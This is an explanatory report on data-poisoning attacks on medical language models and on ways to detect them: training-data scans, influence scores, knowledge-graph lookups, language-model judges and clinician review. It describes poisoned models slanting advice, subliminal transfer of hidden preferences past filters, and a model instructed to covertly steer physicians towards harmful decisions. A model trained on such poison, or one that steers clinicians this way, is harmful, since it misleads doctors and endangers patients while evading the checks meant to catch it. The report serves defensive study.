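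Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, compared models' exam scores with their free-text output. They poisoned pre-training (when a model first learns from a very large body of text) instead of fine-tuning. They replaced part of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with false medical articles written by a language model.

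Alber and colleagues trained a clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens, according to their paper's supplement. In the poisoned models, 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training data was false. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that the false articles covered 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens and tried much smaller shares of poison.

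People read hundreds of passages from the clean and poisoned models to measure harm. Each passage continued a short opening, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "safety" or "may cause". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) calls these openings adversarial, but the ones listed in the supplement are plain and contain no trick or trigger, so the harmful change in the model's behaviour does not depend on a trigger.

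The smallest share of poison that significantly increased harm was 0.001 per cent, in a model with 4 billion weights. According to details from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This presumably means percentage points, since a relative rise of 4.8 per cent would be far too small to detect in a few hundred passages. The effect is modest, about half the size of the invented hospital's naproxen slant.

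Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models matched their clean counterparts on benchmarks routinely used for medical models. The five medical benchmarks were MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, and the clinical knowledge and professional medicine parts of MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects. Together they contain about 6,500 questions. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers averaged the probability of each option over every possible order of the options, because language models tend to favour certain positions. This makes the scores fairer, but it also means they don't measure what the model would write.

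Dilution probably doesn't fully explain why benchmarks miss the change. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also wrote more harmful text on medical subjects that Alber and colleagues had not targeted, so the damage was not confined to a few exam questions. The difference between choosing an option on a benchmark and writing a passage may explain more.

The models may also have had little exam performance to lose, because models this small, trained on so little text, probably answered many of the harder medical questions little better than by guessing. Xie and colleagues found no clear fall in their 1.7-billion-weight model's scores either, and suggested much the same reason. If so, the unchanged scores are weaker evidence about the larger models a hospital would consider. Carew, who summarised the study for clinicians on the site JournalFeed, names its single training dataset as another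 significant limitation.

Some accounts make the result sound closer to clinical practice than it is. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior researcher works, states that the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the supplement describes only small models that the team trained itself. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes more cautiously that good benchmark performance cannot alone serve as a primary safety signal. Yang and colleagues' exam results support this more directly for fine-tuned models, because GPT-4o is a capable model and its exam scores could have fallen a long way.

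### Exam scores without a clean twin

For each of their three tasks, Yang and colleagues gave the exams to a clean and a poisoned version of GPT-4o. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, with the standard error after the ± sign.

| Task and training data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, clean | 81.93 ± 1.08 | 73.58 ± 0.68 | 64.30 ± 1.52 |
| Vaccine, poisoned | 78.87 ± 1.15 | 69.88 ± 0.72 | 62.30 ± 1.53 |
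| Drug, clean | 80.83 ± 1.10 | 73.06 ± 0.69 | 67.70 ± 1.46 |
| Drug, poisoned | 80.20 ± 1.12 | 71.72 ± 0.70 | 61.20 ± 1.52 |
| Test ordering, clean | 80.20 ± 1.12 | 72.36 ± 0.68 | 61.60 ± 1.54 |
| Test ordering, poisoned | 81.46 ± 1.09 | 72.70 ± 0.69 | 64.30 ± 1.51 |

Yang and colleagues' description of the scores as being on the same level is not quite right for the poisoned vaccine model, which scored 3.70 points lower than its clean twin on MedMCQA. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.99 points, so the difference is more than three standard errors. A drop this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance, even among the table's nine comparisons. The poisoned model also did worse than its twin on the other two exams.

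The poisoned drug model fell even further on PubMedQA, by 6.5 points, or about three standard errors. However, the clean models also differed a lot on that exam, with the clean drug model scoring 6.1 points higher than the clean test-ordering model. The poisoned drug model's apparent loss may therefore be due more to the clean drug model's unusually high score than to the poison. This explanation works less well for the vaccine model's MedMCQA result, because the three clean models scored within 1.2 points of one another and the poisoned vaccine model scored 2.5 points below the lowest of them.

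Like the intervals for the recommendation rates, these standard errors leave out variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues also give no exam scores for GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of any loss came from fine-tuning itself.

A hospital that had only the poisoned vaccine model would see scores of 78.87, 69.88 and 62.30 per cent, which look like those of a fairly capable medical model. On PubMedQA, the model scores slightly higher than one of the clean models. With a clean twin, the hospital could see that the poisoned model had lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA, but forgetting or some other difference in training could explain that. The hospital could not tell from the drop that the problem was vaccines. Yang and colleagues' patient test, by contrast, made the fall in vaccine recommendations obvious.

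A clean twin also helps only if the base model is sound. Alber and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, whose original training data was 0.1 per cent poisoned, on 16,407 medical questions and answers for ten passes. This did not significantly reduce the harmful text it produced. If a hospital built both its candidate and its twin on such a model, both would probably have the same fault, so comparing them would show no difference.

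## Can poisoned examples be found in the training data?

A hospital that fine-tunes its own model can search the training examples for poison before training, but one that downloads a finished model usually has no examples to search. The table lists the main search methods, with evidence from this section's studies for medical fine-tuning data.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | Evidence on medical fine-tuning data |
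|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Each example with a log of its origin | Logs that nobody can quietly edit | Proposed only |
| Text scans | The wording of an example with other text | The training text | None |
| Reading by a clinician or language model | The content with medical knowledge | Time and expertise | Proposed, with no measured catch rate |
| Reference checks | The claims in a rationale with a medical database | A database that covers the claim | Proposed only |
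| Influence scores | An example's effect on the weights with the effect that would produce bad answers | A trained model and some bad answers | Tested on half-bad synthetic advice |
| Trait scores | An example's hidden states with a direction that stands for a trait | The base model and a trait to look for | Tested on half-bad synthetic advice |

### Where the records came from

A provenance check can detect tampering without anyone reading the examples. The hospital logs who wrote or changed each record and when, and stores a checksum, which is a short code computed from the record's text that will change if the text is edited. Before training, the hospital computes the codes again. A mismatch would reveal a record that someone altered after it left the clinic, for instance at a data supplier.

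A log can also reveal missing records. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all poisoning research concerns inserted or substituted text, and they call poisoning by deletion understudied. If someone deleted the records of patients who were rightly not given naproxen, every remaining record would be genuine, and only the number of records would be wrong.

Logs are much less useful against an insider whose job includes writing entries, because that person's false entries come from a legitimate source. They can still help once something else has raised suspicion. If several faulty records share an author, the hospital can check everything that person wrote. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an organised group books fake patient visits, and suggest looking for coordinated entries with unusually uniform language. They say the idea is unvalidated and warn that it requires comparisons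 across patients and institutions, which privacy law in the United States and Europe may restrict.

### Odd and repeated text

Text scans are well suited to finding triggers because a meaningless string must appear in many poisoned examples before a model learns to react to it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a scan that divides a word's frequency in the suspect data by its frequency in a reference set. On a dataset with the trigger word "BadMagick", the scan flagged every example containing the trigger and no clean examples.

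A wrong rationale contains no telltale word. One poisoned example that Xie and colleagues print asks which fever pattern is typical of typhoid. The correct answer is continued fever, in which the temperature stays high. The poisoned answer is remittent fever, in which it rises and falls without returning to normal. The rationale explains that bacterial toxins disturb the body's temperature control and so cause large fluctuations. Because the vocabulary is ordinary and the explanation is coherent, a checker has to know about typhoid to spot the error.

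Scans for fluency have the same weakness. They use a language model to compute each text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, and discard texts that score too high. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that such a filter was ineffective against altered medical text because the alterations kept a fluent clinical style. The altered text was in a database that a model consults while answering, but it would be just as hard to detect in fine-tuning data. In a hospital, the filter might also flag genuine notes, because they are full of abbreviations and typing errors.

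Repetition can reveal carelessly written poisoned examples. When Xie and colleagues asked a language model to write poisoned questions about inflammation, the output was so repetitive that they changed their method. A scan for near-duplicates might have caught that first batch. But hospital text is also repetitive, and the same scan would flag notes written from an old discharge template that lists naproxen by default.

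### Reading each example

Xie and colleagues recommend that researchers validate their data by hand. No study in this section, including theirs, measures how many poisoned examples a clinician would catch. At five minutes a record, one person would need about ten months to check the invented hospital's 20,000 records.

Checking a random sample of the records may be enough to raise suspicion. If 5 per cent of the records are poisoned, a random sample of 100 will contain about five poisoned ones. A clinician who recognises only two in every five poisoned records would still have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the clinician would probably also find innocent mistakes, and couldn't tell from one faulty record whether it was poisoned or a mistake.

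A language model can read every training example. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports the most encouraging result, from testing WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers, on a half-good, half-bad mixture of advice. WildGuard's AUROC was 0.9998, which is almost perfect. But the advice wasn't medical, and the bad half was wrong or unsafe by design. A mistaken answer about typhoid or a sensible-sounding prescription for naproxen doesn't look unsafe.

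*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported much worse results with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics ones. It tested several anomaly detectors, which look for examples unlike the rest, and a language model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The attack was meant to make the finished model leak private training data, and the judge assessed matters such as safety, confidentiality and fit with the task. The judge's failure is weak evidence about how well a judge would work if instructed to look for medical errors.

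Xie and colleagues also propose checking rationales against external knowledge bases, though they did not try it. In the typhoid example, software would extract the claim that typhoid typically causes remittent fever and look it up in a textbook or a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as linked pairs. This could work well for settled facts but would be less useful for discharge instructions, which often recommend a treatment without giving a reason.

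None of these checks is well suited to finding a slant. A slant can be what Fendley and colleagues call "clean label" poison, meaning that a human judge would accept every example as correctly labelled. A reference check could flag naproxen for a patient with kidney disease, but the hospital has to count how often naproxen appears to find the rest of the slant.

Counting how often each drug is recommended could work very well in the invented hospital. Suppose 4 per cent of the 19,000 clean records, or 760, recommend naproxen. The 1,000 poisoned records bring the total to 1,760, or 8.8 per cent of the training set. Comparing that with the pharmacy's figures would show that the rate had more than doubled, even if every record looked reasonable. The hospital could run the same comparison for every drug it uses, without guessing the target topic. It would have to allow for legitimate differences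 between clinics and years, and a count would not distinguish poisoning from the faulty template. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the whole distribution of the data, but none of these studies tested this kind of count.

### How good does a checker have to be?

Xie and colleagues' fever experiment gives a rough idea of how much poison a screen could miss and still prevent the hidden behaviour. Their training set had 125 poisoned and 1,300 clean examples. The table shows what happens if the hospital deletes everything flagged by a checker that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean examples.

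| Share of poison caught (%) | Poisoned removed | Clean removed | Poisoned left | New contamination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 0 | 125 | 8.8 |
| 90 | 112 | 65 | 13 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 50 | 65 | 75 | 5.7 |

The better checker left 13 poisoned examples, far fewer than the 63 that had little effect in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Nobody tested the effect of 75 examples. That number is closer to 63 than to the 125 that caused the damage, but the contamination rate of 5.7 per cent is above the 4.6 per cent at which poisoning had little effect. A checker that caught half the poisoned examples would leave about 63, so screening might not need to be especially good.

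The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It treats the poisoned examples that the checker missed as typical, when they would be the ones that looked most plausible. It also assumes that deleting the 65 clean examples does no harm. If the checker tended to flag anything unusual about fever, it could delete many of the correct fever examples, which partly protect the model.

Catching half the poisoned examples would probably not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment, since Epifano found that deleting half the bad medical advice barely reduced it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, models trained on only 295 examples of bad advice became about as misaligned as models trained on the full set of 5,900, of which 295 is 5 per cent. Neither set included good advice, however, so 295 is not a threshold for a mixed dataset.

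A checker that looks for wrong medical advice will also flag innocent errors. Xie and colleagues give no error rate for hospital data, so suppose that one in ten of the invented hospital's 19,000 unpoisoned records contains a medical mistake. A checker that catches 90 per cent of wrong advice, whatever its origin, would flag 900 poisoned records and 1,710 records with innocent errors. If it also flagged 5 per cent of the records with no errors, that would add 855. Only about a quarter of the 3,465 flagged records would be poisoned.

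Deleting the honest mistakes would still benefit patients, but a hospital that always gets thousands of flagged examples has little reason to suspect an attack when it gets 900 more. Clinicians also legitimately disagree about treatment, and Abtahi and colleagues expect biased medication advice to be mistaken for normal clinical variation. They estimate from threat modelling that discovery would take 6 to 12 months.

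### From a bad answer back to the data

Influence functions start from a behaviour of the finished model and estimate how much it would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example z and a behaviour φ, such as giving harmful answers, the score is −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z). The gradient of the training loss on the example is ∇ℓ(z), and training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is why the score has a minus sign. ∇φ is the direction in which the behaviour grows, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the total loss curves in different directions. A high score means that training on the example strengthens the behaviour.

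To use influence scores, the hospital therefore needs a trained model and a collection of its bad answers. If nobody has noticed that the model recommends too much naproxen, the hospital has no bad answers to trace back to the training data. Influence scores are better at finding the cause of a known problem than at screening new data.

On the half-bad advice, the influence scores in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* had an AUROC of 0.9171, well below WildGuard's. Yet removing examples by influence score and retraining changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing them by WildGuard's score, so the best method for detecting bad examples may not be the best for finding the most harmful ones. In a set that contained only bad career advice, removing the most influential fifth of examples cut the share of misaligned answers from about 45 to 40 per cent. Removing the least influential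 fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent, and removing a random fifth barely changed it.

The scores also depend on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. A data supplier therefore could not rely on scores computed on its own model for customers who use different models.

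In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on medical data. Half their examples gave sound advice and half gave bad advice, including a suggestion that a diabetic patient skip every third dose of insulin. They replaced the bad answers with a direction v in the model's hidden states that stands for a trait such as "evil". One of their faster methods scores a training example as v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where a is the hidden state, x is the prompt, y is the training answer and y′ is the base model's answer. An example scores highly if its answer expresses the trait more strongly than the base model's does. The hospital can compute these scores before fine-tuning.

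That method took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples. Standard influence functions took 1,161 seconds and also need H⁻¹ computed in advance. An even simpler version of the method, which leaves out the base model's answer, took 57 seconds. At those speeds, 20,000 examples would take about 47 minutes with the method, six and a half hours with standard influence functions and 19 minutes with the simpler version, though discharge summaries are probably longer than the opinion questions in the timing test.

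Removing the highest-scoring medical examples and retraining made the model substantially less "evil", and the two fast methods did better than standard influence functions. But on school mathematics with planted mistakes, the simplest method sometimes failed entirely. The typhoid rationale seems closer to those mathematics mistakes than to the insulin advice, because it is wrong without being malicious. A hospital would need a direction for clinical error, or for favouring a drug, but Kowal and colleagues tested only directions for evil and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter the user). Their contamination rate was also 50 per cent, ten times the invented hospital's.

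Another approach examines each example's gradient separately, so the hospital doesn't need bad answers or a named trait. *GradSentry* (2026) treats the gradient as a matrix and measures how evenly its strength is spread over the matrix's independent components. Poisoned examples tended to have a more even spread. The method was designed for backdoors, and it is not yet known whether false but fluent rationales produce the same pattern. Xie and colleagues list gradient-based detection as a possible defence but do not test it.

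### When the poison looks harmless

Most of these methods assume that poisoned examples contain errors or that something appears in them too often. The strongest objection to screening comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining lists can become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although having a clinician review the numbers or checking them against a reference book would reveal no fault.

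In Nief and colleagues' tests the effect was fragile. Before this training, the student, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. It was then trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a LoRA adapter of rank 32 (the r of the earlier LoRA formula). Afterwards it mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the question came after the same standing instruction as in training, but in 12.9 per cent when there was no standing instruction. The effect weakened when the rank was very low or very high, disappeared when training changed all the weights, and did not appear in Llama 3.1. It was also largely absent when teacher and student came from different model families.

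Draganov and colleagues' attack avoids several of these limits. A teacher model with a hidden preference for a country, a politician or a religion wrote short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. Student models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, still acquired it. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably prevented this. The word-frequency scan and a language-model judge each caught less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean data, even when the judge was given the method and the target. At that rate, a checker would miss about 118 of the 125 poisoned fever examples.

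Having another model paraphrase every answer did not remove the preference either. GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 44 per cent of tests, compared with 64 per cent for a control with a random tenth of the data removed.

Whether this threatens a hospital depends mainly on who wrote its training data. In both sets of experiments, a model with the trait wrote the training answers. Discharge instructions written by many clinicians don't meet that condition, but synthetic questions from a supplier could, and so could rationales that an outside model added to real cases. Some of the other conditions are easy to meet, since a hospital may well use LoRA and would normally keep the same standing instruction in training and in use.

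The invented hospital's contamination rate of 5 per cent is more reassuring. Draganov and colleagues' main datasets were entirely poisoned, but when they mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000. Both rates are 40 per cent, far above the hospital's. The type of request also mattered. The student model named the target in more than half of tests after training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests, compared with less than a fifth for moderately open-ended ones. Discharge instructions have to follow the patient's record, which may leave less room for a hidden preference.

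The experiments also planted preferences rather than medical errors. Neither study tried to make a model favour one drug, which is a plausible extension, or lose knowledge about fever, which is a more distant one. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned examples looked benign, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. Because reading the examples may not reveal the problem, a hospital that buys synthetic data should ask which model wrote the text and under what instructions.

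## Can checking the model's answers reveal the change?

A hospital can check a candidate model's answers even if it never saw the training data. It can do this in a trial run on old patient records, or in daily use, where it can hold back doubtful drafts before they reach a patient. The checker may be software with a medical database, a second language model or a clinician. These checkers usually judge one answer at a time, so they work best against poisoning that makes individual answers wrong.

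### Looking up each claim

Alber and colleagues built an automatic checker to catch the kind of falsehood that their models had learned from poisoned pre-training data. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes how the software splits an answer into short claims and looks each one up in BIOS, a knowledge graph that other researchers had compiled by algorithm from medical papers and abstracts. Alber and colleagues removed the synonyms from BIOS, leaving 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. Each fact is a triplet of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "may treat" or "may cause".

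An answer goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and writes out its medical claims as triplets. Its instructions tell it to leave out anything vague, such as a claim about "a medication".
2. A small language model called MedCPT turns each concept and relation into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can match "lung cancer" in an answer to "lung carcinoma" in the graph. If the graph contains an exact match, the software ignores the looser ones.
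3. The software looks for the matched triplet in the graph and marks the claim as false if the triplet is absent.
4. A separate language tool looks for negations such as "does not". If it finds one, the software reverses the verdict.

Suppose an answer contains the false sentence "Aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke". Haemorrhagic stroke is caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse. GPT-4 extracts the claim, and the software converts it to the triplet "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke". The graph has no such triplet, so the software flags the sentence.

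The supplement gives the example of a true sentence, "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". Embeddings handle negation badly, so the software matches this sentence to the same triplet as "aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke", fails to find it and marks the claim as false. The fourth step then detects "does not" and reverses the verdict, so the sentence passes.

This reversal can make the software accept false reassurance. If BIOS had no link between naproxen and kidney damage, the software would accept the sentence "Naproxen does not damage the kidneys" because it would treat the missing link as evidence that the drug does not cause this harm.

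### How often the lookup is right

When Alber and colleagues tested the checker on whole passages, it caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content (its sensitivity), and 80.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 85.7 per cent. On single claims, the checker caught 81.3 per cent, with an F1 score of 80.5 per cent. Preferring exact matches helped most, raising the share of false claims caught from 74.0 to 81.2 per cent, probably because a loose match can turn a false claim into a similar true one.

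The F1 score makes the checker look better than it is, because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also reports an accuracy of 78.1 per cent, which is consistent with the other published figures only if about 71 per cent of the passages were harmful. This means the checker wrongly flagged about 56 per cent of the harmless ones. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 score of about 83 per cent.

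A separate set of results labelled "manual" implies a lower false-positive rate of about 22 per cent. The label presumably means that people, rather than GPT-4, extracted the claims. The mix of passages also seems to have differed.

Many of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph. When Alber and colleagues took true claims from BIOS and made false ones by shuffling its triplets, the F1 score rose to 99.3 per cent. The lookup therefore works almost perfectly when the claims are cleanly extracted and the graph covers them. A larger database does not necessarily help. UMLS, which links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies, contained only about 11 per cent of the true, harmless relations in their tests. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

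If the invented hospital ran the checker on 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contained a false medical claim, it would flag 46 of those 50 and, at a false-positive rate of 56 per cent, about 530 of the 950 sound drafts. A clinician would have to read more than ten flagged drafts for each one with a false claim. The false-positive rate for ordinary discharge advice could be higher or lower, depending on how well BIOS covers it.

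The hospital could instead compare the share of drafts the checker flags for the candidate and for a clean twin, since both would trigger similar false alarms. But if poisoning added a false claim to eight more drafts in every hundred, the flagged share would rise by only about three percentage points, because the checker would have flagged many of those drafts anyway.

### Bad advice without a false claim

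The naproxen slant doesn't depend on false claims. The table shows what the checker would do with four pieces of bad advice, assuming BIOS contains the relevant facts.

| Draft advice | Claim to look up | Result | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke | Aspirin may treat haemorrhagic stroke | Flagged | The claim is false |
| Take naproxen for your back pain | Naproxen may treat back pain | Passes | The patient has kidney disease |
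| Have an MRI scan to look for a slipped disc | MRI may diagnose a slipped disc | Passes | The patient doesn't need the scan |
| A letter that leaves out a vaccine | None | Passes | The patient should have the vaccine |

In the second case, the graph may well list kidney disease as a reason not to give naproxen. But the software looks up only the claims in the answer, and none of them is about kidneys. A hospital could extend the check by looking up every recommended drug against the conditions and current drugs in the patient's record. This should catch naproxen for patients with kidney disease, as well as the ibuprofen that Yang and colleagues' poisoned models recommended alongside warfarin. Alber and colleagues did not test such a version. It would still pass naproxen for otherwise healthy patients who would do just as well on a milder painkiller.

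An omitted or refused treatment is also difficult to judge because clean models sometimes give the same advice as poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues found that clean models advised some patients against the Covid-19 vaccine, for reasons including severe chronic illness, a weakened immune system, possible side effects and a patient's inability to give consent. The poisoned models learned to give the same kind of reason, explaining how the vaccine might complicate the patient's existing condition. A reader can't tell from one such refusal whether the model was poisoned. The difference appears only when someone compares how often the clean and poisoned models refuse.

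### A language model as judge

A second language model can check the draft against the patient's record, so it can in principle detect that naproxen is wrong for this patient. But when Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could distinguish clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1 per cent.

That figure is hard to believe as a measure of ordinary accuracy. It probably measures something else, such as the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 recognised. If half the answers were malicious, a judge that called everything clean would be right half the time. If a judge were wrong 99 times out of 100, the hospital could reverse its verdicts and have a very accurate detector.

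Yang and colleagues report the result in one sentence, without giving the instructions to GPT-4, the number of answers or the share that were malicious. The same sentence appears in an earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, which used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The published paper used a version from April 2024 for its main experiments, so the result may come from the older model. The journal's peer-review file, published under the preprint's title, does not clarify any of this because the figure is in neither the reviewers' comments nor the replies to them.

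If GPT-4 did miss almost every malicious answer, the question it was asked may be part of the reason. A request for one more ultrasound doesn't look malicious. But before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended ibuprofen with warfarin to only one patient in 200, which suggests that it could have recognised the danger if asked whether the two drugs were safe together. A hospital that uses a language model as a judge should probably ask it about specific medical risks rather than whether an answer is malicious.

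In February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues published better evidence in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They tested whether language models would accept false medical claims. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, the basic instruction was to identify incorrect or fabricated information, so the models were acting as judges.

The models were given three kinds of text. For the first, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes from the MIMIC database. These recommendations included drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests, and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The second kind consisted of 140 pieces of health misinformation from social media, and the third of 300 short clinical cases that physicians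 had written or checked.

According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted about 32 per cent of the false claims overall, but almost 47 per cent of those in discharge notes and only 9 per cent of those from social media. A typical model in this study would therefore miss nearly half the false recommendations in the kind of text that the invented hospital's model writes. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, said in a statement that a claim's wording affected these models more than whether it was correct. The social media claims may also have been easier to reject because many were well-known myths, such as the supposed benefits of rectal garlic.

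Judge models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45 per cent of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25 per cent. OpenAI's GPT models did best, and the worst model accepted 63.6 per cent. These results suggest that it would be a mistake for a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines to use a small judge to save computing power. Current large models are stronger than those available to a study published in February 2026, so they may also be better judges.

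The models also accepted more false claims when the request included an endorsement from "a senior clinician". When the request claimed that the advice was popular, the share they accepted fell to about one in eight. A hospital should therefore avoid telling the judge that a draft comes from an approved system or that a specialist has already seen it.

Accounts of the study differ on its size. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes 20 models and more than 3.4 million runs, whereas *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, where the study's leaders work, describes nine models and more than a million prompts. The choice of texts matters more. All of them contained fabricated information, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center notes, so the study can't show how often a judge would wrongly flag correct advice. A model that rejected every recommendation would have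 had a perfect score. One model appeared almost immune to false claims only because it declined to answer in the required form.

Checking more drafts won't necessarily make up for a weak judge. A judge that misses half of all false recommendations at random will still catch some of them in a large trial run, but a judge that accepts the advice about cold milk once will probably accept it again. Poisoning tends to produce the same error repeatedly, so the judge could pass every instance. A judge built from the same base model as the candidate might also share its gaps in knowledge, or the poison if the base model was already poisoned, so a model from a different developer would be a safer choice.

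### Asking the same question in other words

A hospital can also test whether the candidate model's advice depends on the exact wording of the request. A journal reviewer suggested this test to Yang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o reword the requests and gave the new versions to the poisoned models. They measured the change in the attack success rate, which is roughly the share of patients for whom poisoning changed the model's recommendation.

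Rewording lowered the success rate by an average of 42.65 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16.87 for Llama-3.3 across all the tasks. Poisoning had changed Llama-3.3's vaccine advice for nearly nine in ten patients, so most of the shift in that model must have remained. Yang and colleagues suggest that rewording worked better on GPT-4o because GPT-4o had written the reworded requests.

Their training method may also explain part of the fall. For each task, the training examples and the original test all used the same question. The models may have learned to link the bad advice partly to that question, which would have acted as a weak trigger. A hospital's candidate model could have the same weakness if its training examples all included the same standing instruction. But the patients' records would still vary, and rewording the instruction would not weaken any link the model had learned between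 naproxen and back pain.

To use the test before deployment, the hospital would give the candidate model each patient's record twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a reworded one. If the model often changed its recommendation, the hospital would have reason to investigate. It would also need to know how often a clean model changes its recommendation, particularly in borderline cases where either decision is reasonable. Yang and colleagues report the effect of rewording only for attacked models, so their experiment gives no false-positive rate.

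That rate would matter a lot if the slant were small. Suppose rewording cut the invented model's naproxen recommendations from 12 to 8 in every hundred patients. The hospital would see a changed answer for about four patients in a hundred, and a clean model could easily change its answers that often. Consistent answers would not be strong evidence of a clean model either, because an attacker who knows about the test can make it less effective.

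### Would clinicians notice?

A hospital may expect the clinician who signs a draft to catch bad advice. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint posted on 7 October 2026, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested how well doctors resist a misleading AI model. The 225 physicians they recruited came from 42 countries and all had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. The physicians used an AI model to help them make a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases.

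Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. In one, the researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards correct options, and in the other towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

| Outcome | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
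| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions for which the model had a target. After adjustment, harmful decisions rose by 47 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 43 to 51), so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from making harmful decisions. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting that the model was systematically steering or manipulating them.

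Barrit and colleagues made their model steer physicians through instructions, not poisoned fine-tuning. The model could keep steering towards its target throughout a conversation, perhaps changing its arguments when a physician objected. A model with a trigger-free shift has no such instructions and may produce only one slanted draft. The 49 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many harmful decisions a poisoned model would cause.

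The finding that few physicians noticed anything is more relevant. The misleading model pushed for options that experts considered harmful, whereas most of the extra naproxen prescriptions at the invented hospital might look acceptable, so a doctor would have less reason to suspect them. However, the physicians in the trial did not know that the model might mislead them, while clinicians who review drafts before deployment would know to look for faults.

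Reports from many doctors could still reveal a problem that each doctor is likely to miss. In the trial, 49 of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions (about one in four) reported something unusual. If ten doctors used an equally misleading model and each independently had the same chance of reporting something, the probability of at least one report would be about 95 per cent. Such reports are less useful the more often doctors also find something odd about a sound model. A slant that affects eight patients in a hundred would probably produce fewer reports.

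Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each received six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. This group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who received correct suggestions, although only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. As in Barrit and colleagues' trial, the researchers introduced the errors directly instead of poisoning a model.

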